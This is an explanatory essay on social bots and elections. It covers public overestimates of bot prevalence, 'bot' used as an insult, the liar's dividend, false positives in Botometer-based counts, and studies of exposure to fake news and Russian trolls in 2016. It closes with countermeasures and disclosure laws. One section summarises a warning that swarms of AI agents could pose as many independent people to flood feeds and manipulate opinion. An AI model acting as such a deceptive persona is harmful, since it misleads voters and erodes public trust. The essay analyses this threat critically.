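People's guesses about the total number of bots are much higher than their judgments of single accounts would suggest. In two experiments in *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, 964 people estimated the share of social media accounts that are bots, sorted 20 Twitter profiles (half of them bots) into bots and humans, and then estimated the share again. Before the task, the average guess was 32%. Twitter's own figure at the time was about 5%, and a 2017 academic estimate was 9% to 15%.

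After the task, the average guess rose to 38%. Participants' confidence that they could recognise a bot fell from 4.8 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. This drop was justified, since their confidence had barely predicted their accuracy. They thought bots influenced other people more than themselves, and the task raised both ratings.

The experiments had no control group that answered the questions twice without seeing any profiles, so some of the change may come from being asked again. Someone who has just seen ten bots among 20 accounts, and doesn't know that the researchers chose the mix, also has reason to raise their estimate of how common bots are. News stories about bots are a selective sample too, since they rarely cover accounts that turn out to belong to real people.

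These guesses are about the share of accounts that are bots, but a voter deciding how much to discount what she reads needs the share of messages. Bots post more than people do, and in some discussions, such as the one about Donald Trump's first impeachment, a third is close to their share of messages. In a local race with hardly any bots, that guess would be far too high, and a voter who made it could still miss the fakes she saw.

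### How "bot" became an insult

When people publicly accuse someone of being a bot, they often mean something other than automation. Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023), in *You are a Bot!*, collected 22 million English Twitter replies from 2007 to 2022 that contained the word "bot". They trained a language model to identify replies that accused another user of being one, and it found about nine million. On average, accusations made up 17% of a year's replies before 2017 and 46% from 2017 on.

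The meaning of the accusation also changed. The researchers looked at which words people used in the same way as "bot". Up to 2016 these included "software", "script" and "machine". From 2017 they included "troll", "idiot" and "moron", and "russian" was added in 2018. In the early years people accused accounts that posted the same greeting every morning, or companies that answered every complaint with the same sentence. Of the 20 largest groups of posts that drew accusations in 2021, 13 were about politics, including vaccines, Trump and Biden. The accusations also became more abusive from about 2015, while ordinary replies on Twitter did not.

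Among 2,670 pairs of US users whose politics the researchers could estimate, most accusers leaned left and most of the accused leaned right. Left-leaning users also accused one another fairly often, while right-leaning users seldom did. Similarly, Democrats in the experiments distinguished more sharply between the two sides. The pattern would also make sense if there were more conservative bots to accuse.

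Assenmacher and colleagues then ran Botometer on 13,638 accounts that at least two people had directly accused. More of them scored as human than as bots. Bot scores were much higher for accounts accused before 2017, and after that the number of accusers had almost no relation to the score. But Botometer makes mistakes, and the researchers could only score accounts that still existed. If Twitter had already removed many of the bots, the remaining accounts would look more human than the full group of accused accounts.

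Private suspicion seems slightly more careful than public accusation. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, used the logs of Botometer's website, where anyone could enter an account name and receive a bot score. Elmas removed bulk requests, which left 1.2 million checks of about 835,000 accounts between September 2020 and June 2023. A check is a better sign of honest doubt than a reply calling someone a bot, because nobody else sees the check.

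Only 16.5% of the accounts checked with Botometer had clearly bot-like scores, while 31.5% had clearly human-like scores and the rest fell in between. The typical checked account was almost four years old and had about four times as many followers as the typical Twitter account. Political slogans, cryptocurrency and advertising were common among checked accounts. Fans of Korean pop groups, who post constantly and repetitively under invented names, were rarely checked. Elmas suggests that suspicion depends more on what an account promotes than on how automated it looks, but it may also be that English-speaking Botometer users seldom came across those fans.

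A name ending in a long string of digits, a popular clue for spotting bots, hardly mattered. Twitter generates such names by default, and 9.6% of the checked accounts had one, compared with 8.8% of active accounts in general. When it explained how its staff identified bots, Twitter also told readers not to assume that an account with a peculiar name was a bot, and said that some real people resemble bots.

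Some users of the site left feedback on the scores. In 3,528 of 5,710 responses, they said the account was human, and most people who explained this answer said the account was their own or that they knew its owner.

As in the five-day experiment, suspicion was more reliable when several people shared it. Of the accounts that at least five people checked on the same day, 28% had bot-like scores. Twitter (now X) had suspended 22% of the accounts in this group by August 2026, compared with about 13% of all checked accounts. Even so, most of the accounts in the group were not clearly bots.

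### The liar's dividend

A politician can exploit this suspicion by dismissing a true story as fake. The benefit they hope to gain is called the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults.

Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal involving one of four politicians. Some then read an invented response in which the politician falsely claimed that the story was fake news or a deepfake. One version of the response suggested that nobody can tell what is true any more. The other, which the researchers call oppositional rallying, blamed enemies and invited supporters to unite behind the politician. Other participants saw an apology, a plain denial or no response.

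Both versions of the false claim raised support for the politician among people of different parties, compared with silence or an apology, when the report was written. Only one of the two studies that used video found an effect, and only for the version that blamed enemies.

The experiments leave it unclear how the liar's dividend works. In a Bayesian account, the politician gains because voters become less sure that the scandal happened. Schiff and colleagues expected this too, but the effect on belief in the scandal was mixed and depended on how they measured it, and trust in the media generally did not fall. Perhaps the false claim gives people an excuse to keep supporting the politician without changing their minds about what he did.

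The claim of misinformation was also only "at least as effective" as a simple denial. If the two work about equally well, politicians have always gained much of the dividend by denying things, and the spread of fakes adds less to it than the name suggests.

None of the five experiments tested a claim about bots. A politician who says "those critics are bots" attacks the people repeating the evidence, rather than the evidence itself, as "that recording is fake" does. The claim about bots may be easier to make, because nobody can examine thousands of accounts as closely as one recording, and because some of the accounts probably are bots. It may also achieve less, since it doesn't challenge the evidence for a documented scandal.

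The result for video may not last. Schiff and colleagues published it in February 2024, and convincing fake footage has since become much cheaper to make, as the deepfake celebrities of the 2026 US midterm campaign showed. When voters regularly see fake video, a false claim that a real video is a deepfake becomes more believable.

### Real people and real footage dismissed as fake

Schiff and colleagues collected examples that predate their experiments. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen "fake photos that date back to 2012". Even if someone had passed off old photographs as new, the genuine ones would still be genuine, but a viewer who couldn't tell them apart had a reason to doubt them all. An American mayor, Jim Fouts, called recordings of him insulting women and Black people "phony, engineered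 tapes", although experts had confirmed they were authentic. He used the enemy-blaming strategy from the experiments, accusing his opponents of releasing the recordings to spoil a ceremony for Martin Luther King Day.

Opponents of a government can use the same tactic. In Gabon, an allegation that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped prompt a failed military coup.

People tend to suspect bots when they see crowds of accounts, rather than when they see recordings. During a Democratic primary debate in summer 2019, Representative Tulsi Gabbard attacked Kamala Harris's record as a prosecutor, and the hashtag #KamalaHarrisDestroyed spread on Twitter. According to the Daily Dot, in the hashtag's busiest hour Harris's press secretary posted a link to an NBC News report that the Russian propaganda machine had backed Gabbard. Soon the discussion under the hashtag was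 all about Russian interference.

Bots may well have helped the hashtag trend. But Gabbard had made the criticism on live television, and whether it was fair did not depend on who repeated it. People who turned from Harris's record to Russian accounts learned nothing more about the record. A real or suspected bot campaign can crowd out a genuine argument by drawing attention away from it.

Journalists can make the mistake too. CNN suggested that the account @2020fight was fake, partly because its profile picture showed a Brazilian model. Disinformation researchers writing in HuffPost found no convincing evidence that a foreign actor controlled it, and some evidence that its owner was genuine. They agreed that the picture was not the owner's, but pointed out that millions of real people use someone else's photo, which makes it weak evidence that an account is fake.

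On 3 October 2022, Elon Musk, who was then buying Twitter, asked his followers to vote on a peace plan for Ukraine. When the vote went against the plan, he blamed a "bot attack". Bots may have voted, but real people clearly opposed the plan too, including Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, who published a plan of his own. On 22 and 23 October, many users ran Botometer checks on Ukrainian- and Russian-language political accounts, including Podolyak's. Elmas connects this burst of checks with Musk's dispute with Ukrainian officials, but the timing alone does not prove that his remark caused it.

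Supporters who organise openly are especially easy to mistake for software because they post the same things at the same times. Georgescu's Telegram volunteers in Romania may have looked automated for this reason, and DFRLab's list of bot-like accounts in Canada probably included some real people. People on such a list cannot easily prove they are real, and voters who read about "bots" in the replies cannot tell which angry comments came from fellow citizens.

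## How much of this reaches voters and what it changes

Researchers counting bots, like voters reading angry replies, can mistake real people for bots. Even an accurate count would not show how many voters saw the bots' posts or what effect the posts had.

### How researchers score accounts

Most published percentages come from programs that score one account at a time, usually Botometer. Botometer fetched an account's 200 latest tweets and recent tweets that mentioned it, then turned them into more than 1,000 numbers describing the profile, the timing of posts, the language and the account's contacts (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022, *Botometer 101*). It applied rules learned from accounts that people had labelled as bots or humans. Each rule classified the account as more like one group or the other, and the program combined the results into a score between 0 and 1.

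A score of 0.7 means only that an account looks more bot-like than one that scores 0.3, not that it has a 70% chance of being a bot. To estimate the percentage of accounts that are bots, researchers have to choose a cut-off, and different studies have chosen 0.43, 0.5 and 0.76.

When Botometer scored a random bot and a random human from its own labelled accounts, it gave the bot the higher score about 99% of the time. Yang and colleagues warn that it may be less accurate on accounts unlike those in its training data, inactive accounts and accounts in languages other than English.

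### Why a good classifier can give a bad count

Suppose a classifier catches 80% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of humans, and a researcher runs it on 10,000 accounts that discuss an election. If 500 of the accounts are bots, it flags 400 of them, along with 475 of the 9,500 humans. The researcher reports that 8.75% of the accounts are bots, although the true share is 5% and more than half of the flagged accounts are people.

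| True share of bots | Share the classifier flags | Share of flagged accounts that are human |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5% | 100% |
| 1% | 5.75% | 86% |
| 5% | 8.75% | 54% |
| 15% | 16.25% | 26% |

The rarer bots are, the more the result reflects the classifier's mistakes. In the row for 1%, the classifier wrongly flags only 5% of humans, yet 86% of the accounts it flags are human. These two percentages are easy to confuse. *Botometer 101* uses the term "false positive rate" for the share of flagged accounts that are human, although it normally means the share of humans flagged.

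A researcher who knows both error rates can calculate the true share of bots by subtracting 5 percentage points from the flagged share and dividing by 0.75. But small errors in those rates can change the result a lot. If the classifier flags 8% of humans instead of 5%, a flagged share of 8.75% means that only about 1% of the accounts are bots, rather than 5%.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested the bot-detection tool Botometer on 4,134 accounts that should have been easy to classify: members of the German and US parliaments, openly labelled bots, and accounts from Botometer's own training data. They ran it every day for three months in 2019 and weighted the results to match a population in which 15% of accounts are bots. At a cut-off score of 0.76, 41% of the flagged accounts were human, and Botometer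 missed about 80% of the bots.

These figures imply that the bot detector flagged only about 2.5% of the humans, and that a researcher using it would have reported about 5% bots when the true share was 15%. A bot count can therefore be far too low even when many of the accounts in it are people. The results were worse for German accounts. In a mixture of German politicians and bots, 76% of the flagged accounts were human.

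Botometer's scores also changed from day to day, and 27% of the openly labelled, mostly English-language bots were above the cut-off on some days and below it on others. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested the third version of Botometer and acknowledge that the fourth performed better overall.

### The dispute over whether the bots were there at all

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, concluded that studies based on Botometer had investigated only false alarms. They argue that the method is circular, because researchers who expect more bots choose a lower cut-off and therefore find more. Keeping the default cut-off does not help, because it also carries an assumption about how common bots are.

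This argument is only partly right. A researcher who knows the error rates for the accounts she is studying can use the correction above to estimate the share of bots without knowing it in advance. In practice, she has to check a sample by hand to learn those rates, which many studies did not do.

Keller and Klinger estimated that the share of bots among the Twitter followers of German parties rose from 7.1% to 9.9% during the 2017 election campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil tried to repeat the study in May 2019 with the same cut-off, Botometer flagged 51.8% of about 522,000 followers. They examined every 2,500th flagged account, 109 in all, and judged that none was a bot. More than a fifth of these accounts had tweeted only once, which was enough for a score near the maximum. One of them belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017.

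They also sampled from the 197,971 accounts that another team had counted as bots in a study of tweets about vaccines. Of the 121 sampled accounts that still existed, 116 showed no sign of automation. Many belonged to doctors, nurses and researchers writing under their own names. The other five used some automation, for purposes such as advertising science jobs, and none was spreading criticism of vaccines.

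Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) replied point by point in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. Two of them, Yang and Menczer, had helped build Botometer. The group objects that Gallwitz and Kreil used a shifting definition of "bot". Botometer's makers count partly automated accounts as bots, while Gallwitz and Kreil treated accounts that automatically post news headlines or copy posts from another app as human. Cresci and colleagues add that the German test was not a real replication, because it used different followers and a different detection model, ignored suspended accounts and inspected only 0.04% of the accounts.

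The small sample is the weakest of these objections. If 3% of the flagged followers had been bots, a representative sample of 109 would have contained no bots only about 4% of the time. The definition of a bot matters more, but a broader one would still leave most of the flagged accounts human. Gallwitz and Kreil describe eight accounts in the German sample as posting through games or other apps, and even if those count as bots, 93% of the sample were ordinary users. In the vaccine sample, the human share would still be 88% if all 11 deleted accounts had been bots.

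Gallwitz and Kreil overstate their case when they write that they have "yet to see a single credible example" of a malicious social bot. Twitter's own records of the 2011 attack on Russian protest hashtags show more than 25,000 fake accounts. Cresci and colleagues are also right that one classifier's failure does not discredit the whole field of bot detection, which includes methods for finding groups of accounts.

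The dispute weakens the counts for the 2016 US election, which also relied on Botometer. Shao's team classified 6% of the accounts in their random sample as bots. A classifier that wrongly flags 5% of humans would produce nearly that result from a sample with no bots. The finding that a small group of very active accounts posted about a third of the links to low-credibility articles still holds, whether people or software ran those accounts.

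### Groups, removals and passionate supporters

Other methods compare accounts with one another and look for groups whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence. Cresci and colleagues think these methods may help with unfamiliar bots, which classifiers struggle to detect, but Yang and colleagues object that each method finds only the behaviour it was designed to find. Similar behaviour also does not prove that accounts are automated, because people can coordinate too, as Georgescu's volunteers in Romania did by following instructions on Telegram.

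Researchers can also look for fake accounts by checking which ones later disappear. Platforms can base removals on evidence that outsiders lack, such as login records. *The footprint of campaign strategies in Farsi Twitter* examined two opposing groups of users who had discussed Iran's 2021 presidential election. Two weeks after the vote, 7.53% of the accounts in one group and 7.16% in the other were gone. The paper treats this as a sign of manipulation, but it counts deleted accounts together with suspended ones, and people delete their own accounts for many reasons. Removals also miss fake accounts that the platform has not found.

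Account removals are more useful for comparing politicians. In July 2018 Twitter purged large numbers of bots, and follower counts fell overnight. Silva and Proksch used the drop to estimate which politicians in the European Union had the most bot followers, and found that radical right politicians lost the most followers, according to *Promoting and countering misinformation during Australia’s 2019–2020 bushfires*. The drop does not show who paid for the bots.

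Classifiers can mistake passionate supporters for bots. In *Political Communities on Twitter*, Abdine, Guo and colleagues (2022) collected 62.6 million tweets from the weeks before the 2022 French presidential election. They scored the 47,578 users most closely connected by retweets and estimated that at least 15% were bots. They warn that some real supporters will tweet #MélenchonPrésident a hundred times a day. Spam accounts also inflate the apparent bot support for popular candidates by attaching popular hashtags to advertisements.

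Abdine and colleagues estimated that bots made up a similar share of accounts in every political camp, from 15% to 20%, and conjectured that nobody had run a large bot operation. However, a classifier that mistook the same proportion of enthusiasts for bots in every camp would also produce similar shares. This classifier may have found too many bots because they made up 72% of the accounts used to train it, although the researchers raised the cut-off for labelling an account a bot from 50% to 75% as a precaution.

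By the paper's counts, the flagged accounts posted between 22% and 33% of each camp's tweets, including retweets. (The paper gives higher percentages because it divides automated tweets by human tweets instead of by all tweets.) These figures measure how much the accounts posted, which can be very different from how much of it voters saw.

*How many bots are on Twitter?* (Nieman Lab, 2022), an article by Botometer's makers, makes a similar distinction. It describes the question Twitter and Elon Musk argued over, whether fewer than 5% of accounts were fake, as hard to answer and beside the point. A million fake accounts that nobody follows may do less harm than a hundred that reply to every post by a party leader.

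### Who saw fake news in 2016

Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, estimated what voters had in their feeds. They matched voter registration records to Twitter accounts and studied 16,442 people active between 1 August and 6 December 2016. They sampled tweets from the accounts each person followed and kept the political ones that linked to outside websites. Like Shao's team, they judged publishers instead of single stories, and they classified 300 sites as fake news sources.

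These sites supplied 5% of all the political links in the panel's feeds, but 1% of the people received 80% of them. For everyone else, fake sources made up an average of 1.18% of political links, or about 204 links per person in the last month of the campaign. If people saw about 5% of what their feeds could show them, they saw about ten of these links.

Exposure was probably less concentrated than the 80% figure suggests, because that figure counts links that could have appeared in a feed, whether or not anyone read them. The median panel member had 49 political links a day in their feed, while the median person among the heaviest 1% had almost 4,700, which is more than anyone reads.

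Exposure was also uneven among the other 99%. Fake sources supplied at least 5% of the political links for 16.3% of people on the right and 2.5% on the left. Older people had more fake news in their feeds, as did people who followed politics closely. Those with ten times as many political links had about double the share of fake ones.

Sharing was even more concentrated than exposure. About 80% of the links to fake sources that the panel shared came from 0.1% of its members, or roughly 16 accounts. The median account in this group tweeted 71 times a day, while the median panel member tweeted once every ten days. Grinberg and colleagues tried to exclude bots, but thought that many of these accounts were cyborgs, run by real voters with some help from software. Unlike most bots, such accounts have human followers, so they can pollute feeds in a way that a count of bots would miss.

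### Bots compared with verified accounts

González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021), in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, studied how messages spread during events such as demonstrations and strikes. They compared the positions of bots, ordinary users and verified accounts in the network of who passed on whose messages. They used about 1.5 million tweets, according to González-Bailón's talk *The Influence of Automated Accounts on Social Media* (2021). Penn Today's *Twitter bots may not be as influential as you think* reports that verified media accounts were more central than bots, although there were far fewer of them.

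Bots still attracted more attention than ordinary human accounts, so they would have been serious competition for citizens trying to be heard, though fairly marginal for voters who followed the news through newspapers' accounts.

The comparison covers only messages passing through a network, not other ways of reaching people. Annenberg School for Communication's *Twitter Bots May Not Be as Influential as You Think* quotes González-Bailón as saying that further studies are needed to learn whether bots have more influence when they hijack hashtags or game the ranking of posts. The attacks on hashtags in Syria and Russia used these methods. At the time of the study, Twitter gave the verified badge to notable accounts whose identity it had checked. X now sells the badge, so a verified account today may not belong to a news organization.

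### Russian trolls and American voters

The best evidence about how such exposure affects voters concerns the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times between April 2016 and the November presidential election. They also recorded which posts from foreign influence campaigns appeared in the users' timelines.

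About 70% of the sample had at least one such post, and Russian accounts wrote most of them. From this, Eady and colleagues estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen Russian posts on Twitter in the eight months before the election. But the most exposed 1% of the sample received 70% of the Russian posts, and the most exposed 10% received 98%. In the last month, people had an average of about four Russian posts a day in their timelines, along with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians, but the median person had no Russian posts. Strong Republicans, most of whom already supported Donald Trump, had about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents.

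Few people followed the Russian accounts themselves. By election day, 75% to 80% of the posts reached people through retweets by ordinary accounts they followed. Direct infiltration was therefore rare, although infiltration did the most damage in the SimSoM simulations.

Eady and colleagues then used surveys to look for changes in people's ideology, how far apart they thought the candidates were, and their views on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border. People with more Russian posts in their timelines did not change their views in any consistent direction. For 17 of the 18 measures, the researchers could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is small.

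The result for votes was similar. The estimated change in support for Trump was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so if they voted at similar rates to everyone else, a shift of 0.78 points among them would have moved the whole electorate by about 0.16 points. Even if all of those voters had switched from Hillary Clinton to Trump, the gap between the candidates would have changed by about a third of a point, less than Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin.

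The study was observational, so it cannot prove that the posts had no effect. People who followed accounts that retweeted Russian trolls already differed from other users. The study also covered only one platform and one operation. Still, the evidence against a large effect on votes through Twitter is strong, because the few people who received most of the posts were already the most inclined to support Trump.

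### What a missing effect on votes leaves open

The attitude figures are evidence only against persuasion, but the exposure figures are also evidence against crowding out. If the median user had no Russian posts in her timeline, they could not have crowded out other posts there. Fake links that make up 1.18% of the political links in a feed are also too few to bury the rest. These sources appear to have done little harm to the home feeds of ordinary Twitter users in 2016.

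That conclusion does not extend to hashtag pages, search results or replies, since neither study measured them. The data on fake news sources would also exclude commercial spam and copied slogans without a link.

The attitude figures do not show how hard it was to find or trust reliable information, because the surveys did not measure how long people took to find a reliable report or whether they dismissed genuine posts as the work of trolls.

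People can start discounting real political opinions without ever seeing a fake post. Americans who never saw a Russian post heard about them for years afterwards, and some began to suspect that real opponents were fake. Eady and colleagues similarly note that foreign campaigns may succeed by provoking a domestic reaction to the campaign itself.

The 2016 race was also unusually hard to influence because voters had already seen years of coverage of both candidates. The voter in the county board race starts with almost no information, so ten false stories in a month could make up most of what she knows about a candidate.

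### Bots and what candidates talk about

Bots may affect voters by changing what campaigns discuss. *Study: How bots influence Ohio elections on social media* (Donaldson, 2026) reports on research led by Miami University in Ohio. The team analysed 900,000 tweets by candidates, journalists and other users about the state's 2022 races for governor, the US Senate and 15 US House seats.

The lead researcher, Philip Arceneaux, said bots had increased the prominence or negative tone of issues in every comparison the team made. Campaigns were more likely than the press or the public to take up an issue that bots were pushing. He said the bots "elbowed the campaigns into talking about this more" than they may have wanted.

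This is plausible because campaign staff watch social media closely and have reasons to answer attacks quickly. Bots could also influence voters who never see their posts this way. If the county board candidate spends a week denying a bribe, she doesn't explain her plan for the roads that week, and the local paper probably reports the denial.

The causal claim is uncertain, however, because bots, campaigns and reporters all respond to the same events. Bots can respond within seconds, so they may appear to lead a discussion that would have happened without them. The study also depends on identifying bots correctly, and the people most likely to be mistaken for bots are activists, whom campaigns have good reason to listen to.

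Bulat and Hilbert (2024), in *A Dynamical Systems Approach to Bots and Online Political Communication*, looked for effects on the discussion as a whole. They collected about 395,000 tweets about the first Democratic presidential debate of 2019, scored each for anger, fear, sadness, joy and disgust, and measured how well the emotional tone of earlier tweets predicted that of later ones. The emotional tone was more complex and harder to predict when bots were more active. This is interesting because bots follow simple rules, but it is a correlation, and it is unclear whether a reader would notice the difference.

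### Less trust and more use of a trusted newspaper

People who learn that fakes are common might give up on news or turn to an outlet they already know. Campante and co-authors tested this in a 2025 field experiment with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. Randomly chosen readers received material showing how hard it is to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones. They became more worried about misinformation and trusted the news less, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung.

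But their daily visits to the paper's digital content rose by about 2.5% in the days after the experiment. Five months later, subscriber retention was about 1.1% higher, or roughly a third fewer cancellations.

Readers can trust a news source less and still use it more, because they compare it with other sources. Suppose a reader thinks that 95% of the stories in her newspaper are accurate and that 80% of those on unfamiliar sites are. After learning about fake articles, she lowers these figures to 90% and 50%. Her newspaper's advantage has grown from 15 points to 40, so she has more reason to read it even though she trusts it less.

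This is among the more encouraging findings about information pollution, but the participants already read a large, well-known newspaper, and the experiment concerned fake pictures, not bots. A voter who doesn't already trust an outlet can't fall back on one, and she groups a new local paper she has never heard of with the unfamiliar sites. The effect could therefore help established national outlets while making it harder for small ones to find readers.

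### Whether language models change the picture

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue that findings about older botnets are a poor guide to future campaigns. They accept that field experiments on influence campaigns find modest attitude changes, if any, and note that exposure to Russian posts in 2016 was concentrated among few users. But they attribute these weak effects to the cost of human labour, blunt messages and slow adjustment, and think language models remove all three limits.

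They describe a swarm as a large group of AI agents that pose as different people, share a goal and adjust to how others respond. One operator could run thousands of these agents for months. Several of the harms they predict are forms of information pollution. Cheap generated posts could overwhelm timelines and make real conversations harder to find. People could overrate a claim because many apparently independent accounts agree on it, and could mistake one another for bots. Users and ranking systems might respond by favouring accounts with large followings, which would hurt honest minor candidates.

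Sceptics can answer that labour was never the main limit on persuasion, since traditional campaigns with plenty of money and skilled writers also change few votes. Eady and colleagues cite research on targeted political advertising that found an average effect of about 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. If professionals who can buy advertising achieve so little, fluent text from unknown accounts may not do much better. Bulat and Hilbert also cite research suggesting that most political bots are simple spammers whose content seldom spreads beyond their existing audience.

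The disagreement is largely about whether production or attention limited earlier campaigns. Easily generated text makes a large difference if the limit was production, but if it was attention, an operator who writes a hundred times as many posts mostly fills the same few feeds. The evidence so far is mixed. The Russian-backed site DCWeekly doubled its output with AI while its articles remained about as persuasive as before. This fits the sceptics' view of persuasion, but the extra articles make reliable information harder to find for anyone searching the topics the site covered.

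Laboratory studies give more support to the warning. Donaldson mentions research published in Nature and Science in December 2025, in which conversations with AI chatbots moved participants' views or candidate preferences by between a few and more than ten percentage points. Those participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, whereas an account on a social network first has to persuade a stranger to answer. To match the laboratory results, a swarm would have to win real followers or hold real conversations on a large scale. The number of genuine users who follow or reply to such accounts is therefore a better warning sign than the number of accounts.

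Decades of research on many media found that campaigns rarely change votes in high-profile contests, and this probably still holds. The finding that a few people receive most of the pollution is less certain, because the older studies behind it looked at feeds built from accounts that users followed. TikTok and the default feed on X recommend posts from strangers, so pollution could now reach people who never chose it. Romania's 2024 election suggests that this can happen.

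Bots have also become harder to count. In *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, a review that discusses GPT-4-generation models, Ferrara (2023) expects bots to be difficult to detect by their wording and recommends looking for signs of coordination across several platforms. A low bot count is therefore weaker evidence today than it was in 2016 that a discussion has few bots.

The November 2026 midterms are a test of these arguments, but the evidence so far mostly concerns what operators posted, such as Matryoshka's celebrity videos with their inflated view counts. Pew Research Center surveyed people after the vote and recorded how many struggled to tell which election information was true, but not why. An estimate like those for 2016 would require recording what appeared in the feeds of a large sample of voters, which has become expensive on X.

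## Countermeasures and their side effects

Countermeasures against information pollution either reduce the junk that voters see or make reliable reports easier to find. In the earlier example, a voter with four genuine reports among 36 pieces of junk had to open 8.2 items on average to reach a genuine one. If a platform removes half of the junk, the average falls to 4.6. If it instead adds four genuine reports, the average falls to 5.0. Most public debate is about removal, although adding reliable material is much less likely to silence anyone.

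### Removing fake accounts

Removing a fake account stops everything it does, including following, posting and liking. But platforms miss many fake accounts and often find the others too late, and removing an account after election day doesn't help voters who saw its posts. In NATO StratCom COE's test, platforms removed only about half of the accounts that delivered fake engagement. Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, identified groups of accounts that posted near-identical videos before the 2024 US election. Only a small fraction of these accounts appeared to have been suspended or removed.

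Removing accounts faster means acting on weaker evidence, which harms real people. If 500 of 10,000 accounts are bots, the classifier in the earlier example would remove 400 bots and 475 people. With a stricter cut-off, it might catch 40% of bots and flag 0.1% of humans, removing 200 bots and about ten people. A platform that wants to avoid silencing people therefore has to leave many bots in place or use milder measures against accounts it is unsure about.

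Activists who post often and share a campaign's material are most at risk of losing their accounts by mistake. Someone who loses an account the week before a vote may not win an appeal until after it. Luceri and colleagues warn that detection tools could mislabel legitimate activism as inauthentic, and that people could use them to suppress dissent.

### Limits on posting and following

Posting limits work against flooding by a few very busy accounts. In the busiest week of the Syrian botnet of 2012, the median core bot sent about 820 tweets a day. A limit of 100 a day would have cut that by 88% without affecting most ordinary users. It also would not have affected the median account among the heaviest sharers of fake news in 2016, which tweeted 71 times a day.

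The same posting limit would have done nothing against the 2011 attack on Russian protest hashtags, because the 25,860 accounts involved sent only about 17 tweets each over two days. The attackers could draw on a large pool of unused accounts, so checks on account creation would have helped more.

Limits or warnings on following target infiltration, which did more damage than flooding in the SimSoM simulations. There is less evidence that they work on real people. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) reports a field experiment with followers of misinformation accounts in which nudges did not change their follow networks. These followers may like what the accounts post, and a prompt gives them little reason to unfollow. A platform could instead stop new accounts from following thousands of people in the hope of being followed back, which doesn't depend on persuading anyone.

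Most people who saw the Russian trolls' posts in 2016 saw them through retweets by ordinary accounts, so even an effective limit on following would not have kept the posts from most of that audience. Follower numbers matter even less on TikTok.

### Discounting suspicious engagement

A platform that suspects an account is automated can let it post but ignore its likes, views and comments when ranking content. Mistakes then do much less harm, because a person wrongly suspected can still post.

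A minor candidate with 1,000 genuine mentions a day might buy 10,000 fake ones. If the platform ignores 80% of the fake mentions and wrongly ignores 5% of the genuine ones, it counts 2,950 instead of 11,000. An honest rival with 1,000 mentions drops to 950. The buyer still gains, but her total is about three times her rival's instead of eleven times.

Ranking search results can hide some spam, as Twitter's default search did during the 2011 attack on Russian hashtags, but it gave less protection against the spam in searches for Chinese cities in 2022.

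The platform also has to correct the numbers it displays. If it ignores fake views in its ranking but leaves them in the public count, the video will still look popular. But if it removes them, operators can watch the number drop and learn which of their accounts the platform has caught.

### Putting reliable sources in front of voters

In a two-week field experiment, Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025) asked 3,395 Instagram or WhatsApp users in France and Germany to follow two accounts and switch on notifications. They report the results in *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*. According to UC Davis' *Mainstream News in Your Feed Sharpens Fact-Checking Skills*, participants who followed mainstream news accounts learned more about current events, trusted journalism more and became better at telling true stories from false ones. They did not spend less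 time on the platforms.

This is infiltration in reverse, because a reliable source's posts go straight into the feed of anyone who follows it. But the researchers had to ask people to follow the accounts, and voters who avoid the news may not follow them unprompted. The national outlets that people are most likely to follow also report little about county boards.

Platforms and search engines can place a link to the election authority above the results when someone searches for a candidate or a polling station. The European Commission's March 2024 guidelines recommend that large platforms give users access to official information about how and where to vote. A link works well for those questions because one official source has the right answer, so fake articles and spam further down the page matter little. It cannot help a voter find out whether a candidate took a bribe, because election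 authorities do not investigate that. If little has been published about the allegation, there may also be no reliable page to promote.

Choosing which sources to promote also gives a platform power over which news voters see. If it promotes only outlets with established ratings, a new, honest local paper ranks alongside the fake ones.

### Labels for automation and origin

A label gives readers information about a post's source without removing the post. The main difficulty with labeling automated accounts is that the operators who do harm have the least reason to label themselves.

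California's bot disclosure law shows how little a duty to disclose can cover. Under the law, passed in 2018 and in force since July 2019, it is illegal to use a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law has several limits:

- It defines a bot as an account whose actions or posts are all or almost all automated, so it leaves out trolls and many cyborgs.
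- It applies only on sites and apps with at least ten million monthly US users.
- It places no duty on the platforms to find or label bots.
- A prosecutor must show that the operator intended to deceive, which is hard when nobody knows who the operator is.

Bots that only raise a view count may escape it as well, because they do not obviously communicate with anyone.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that talk to people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Providers of AI generators must mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The same duty applies to AI-written text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act set 2 August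 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add the marks.

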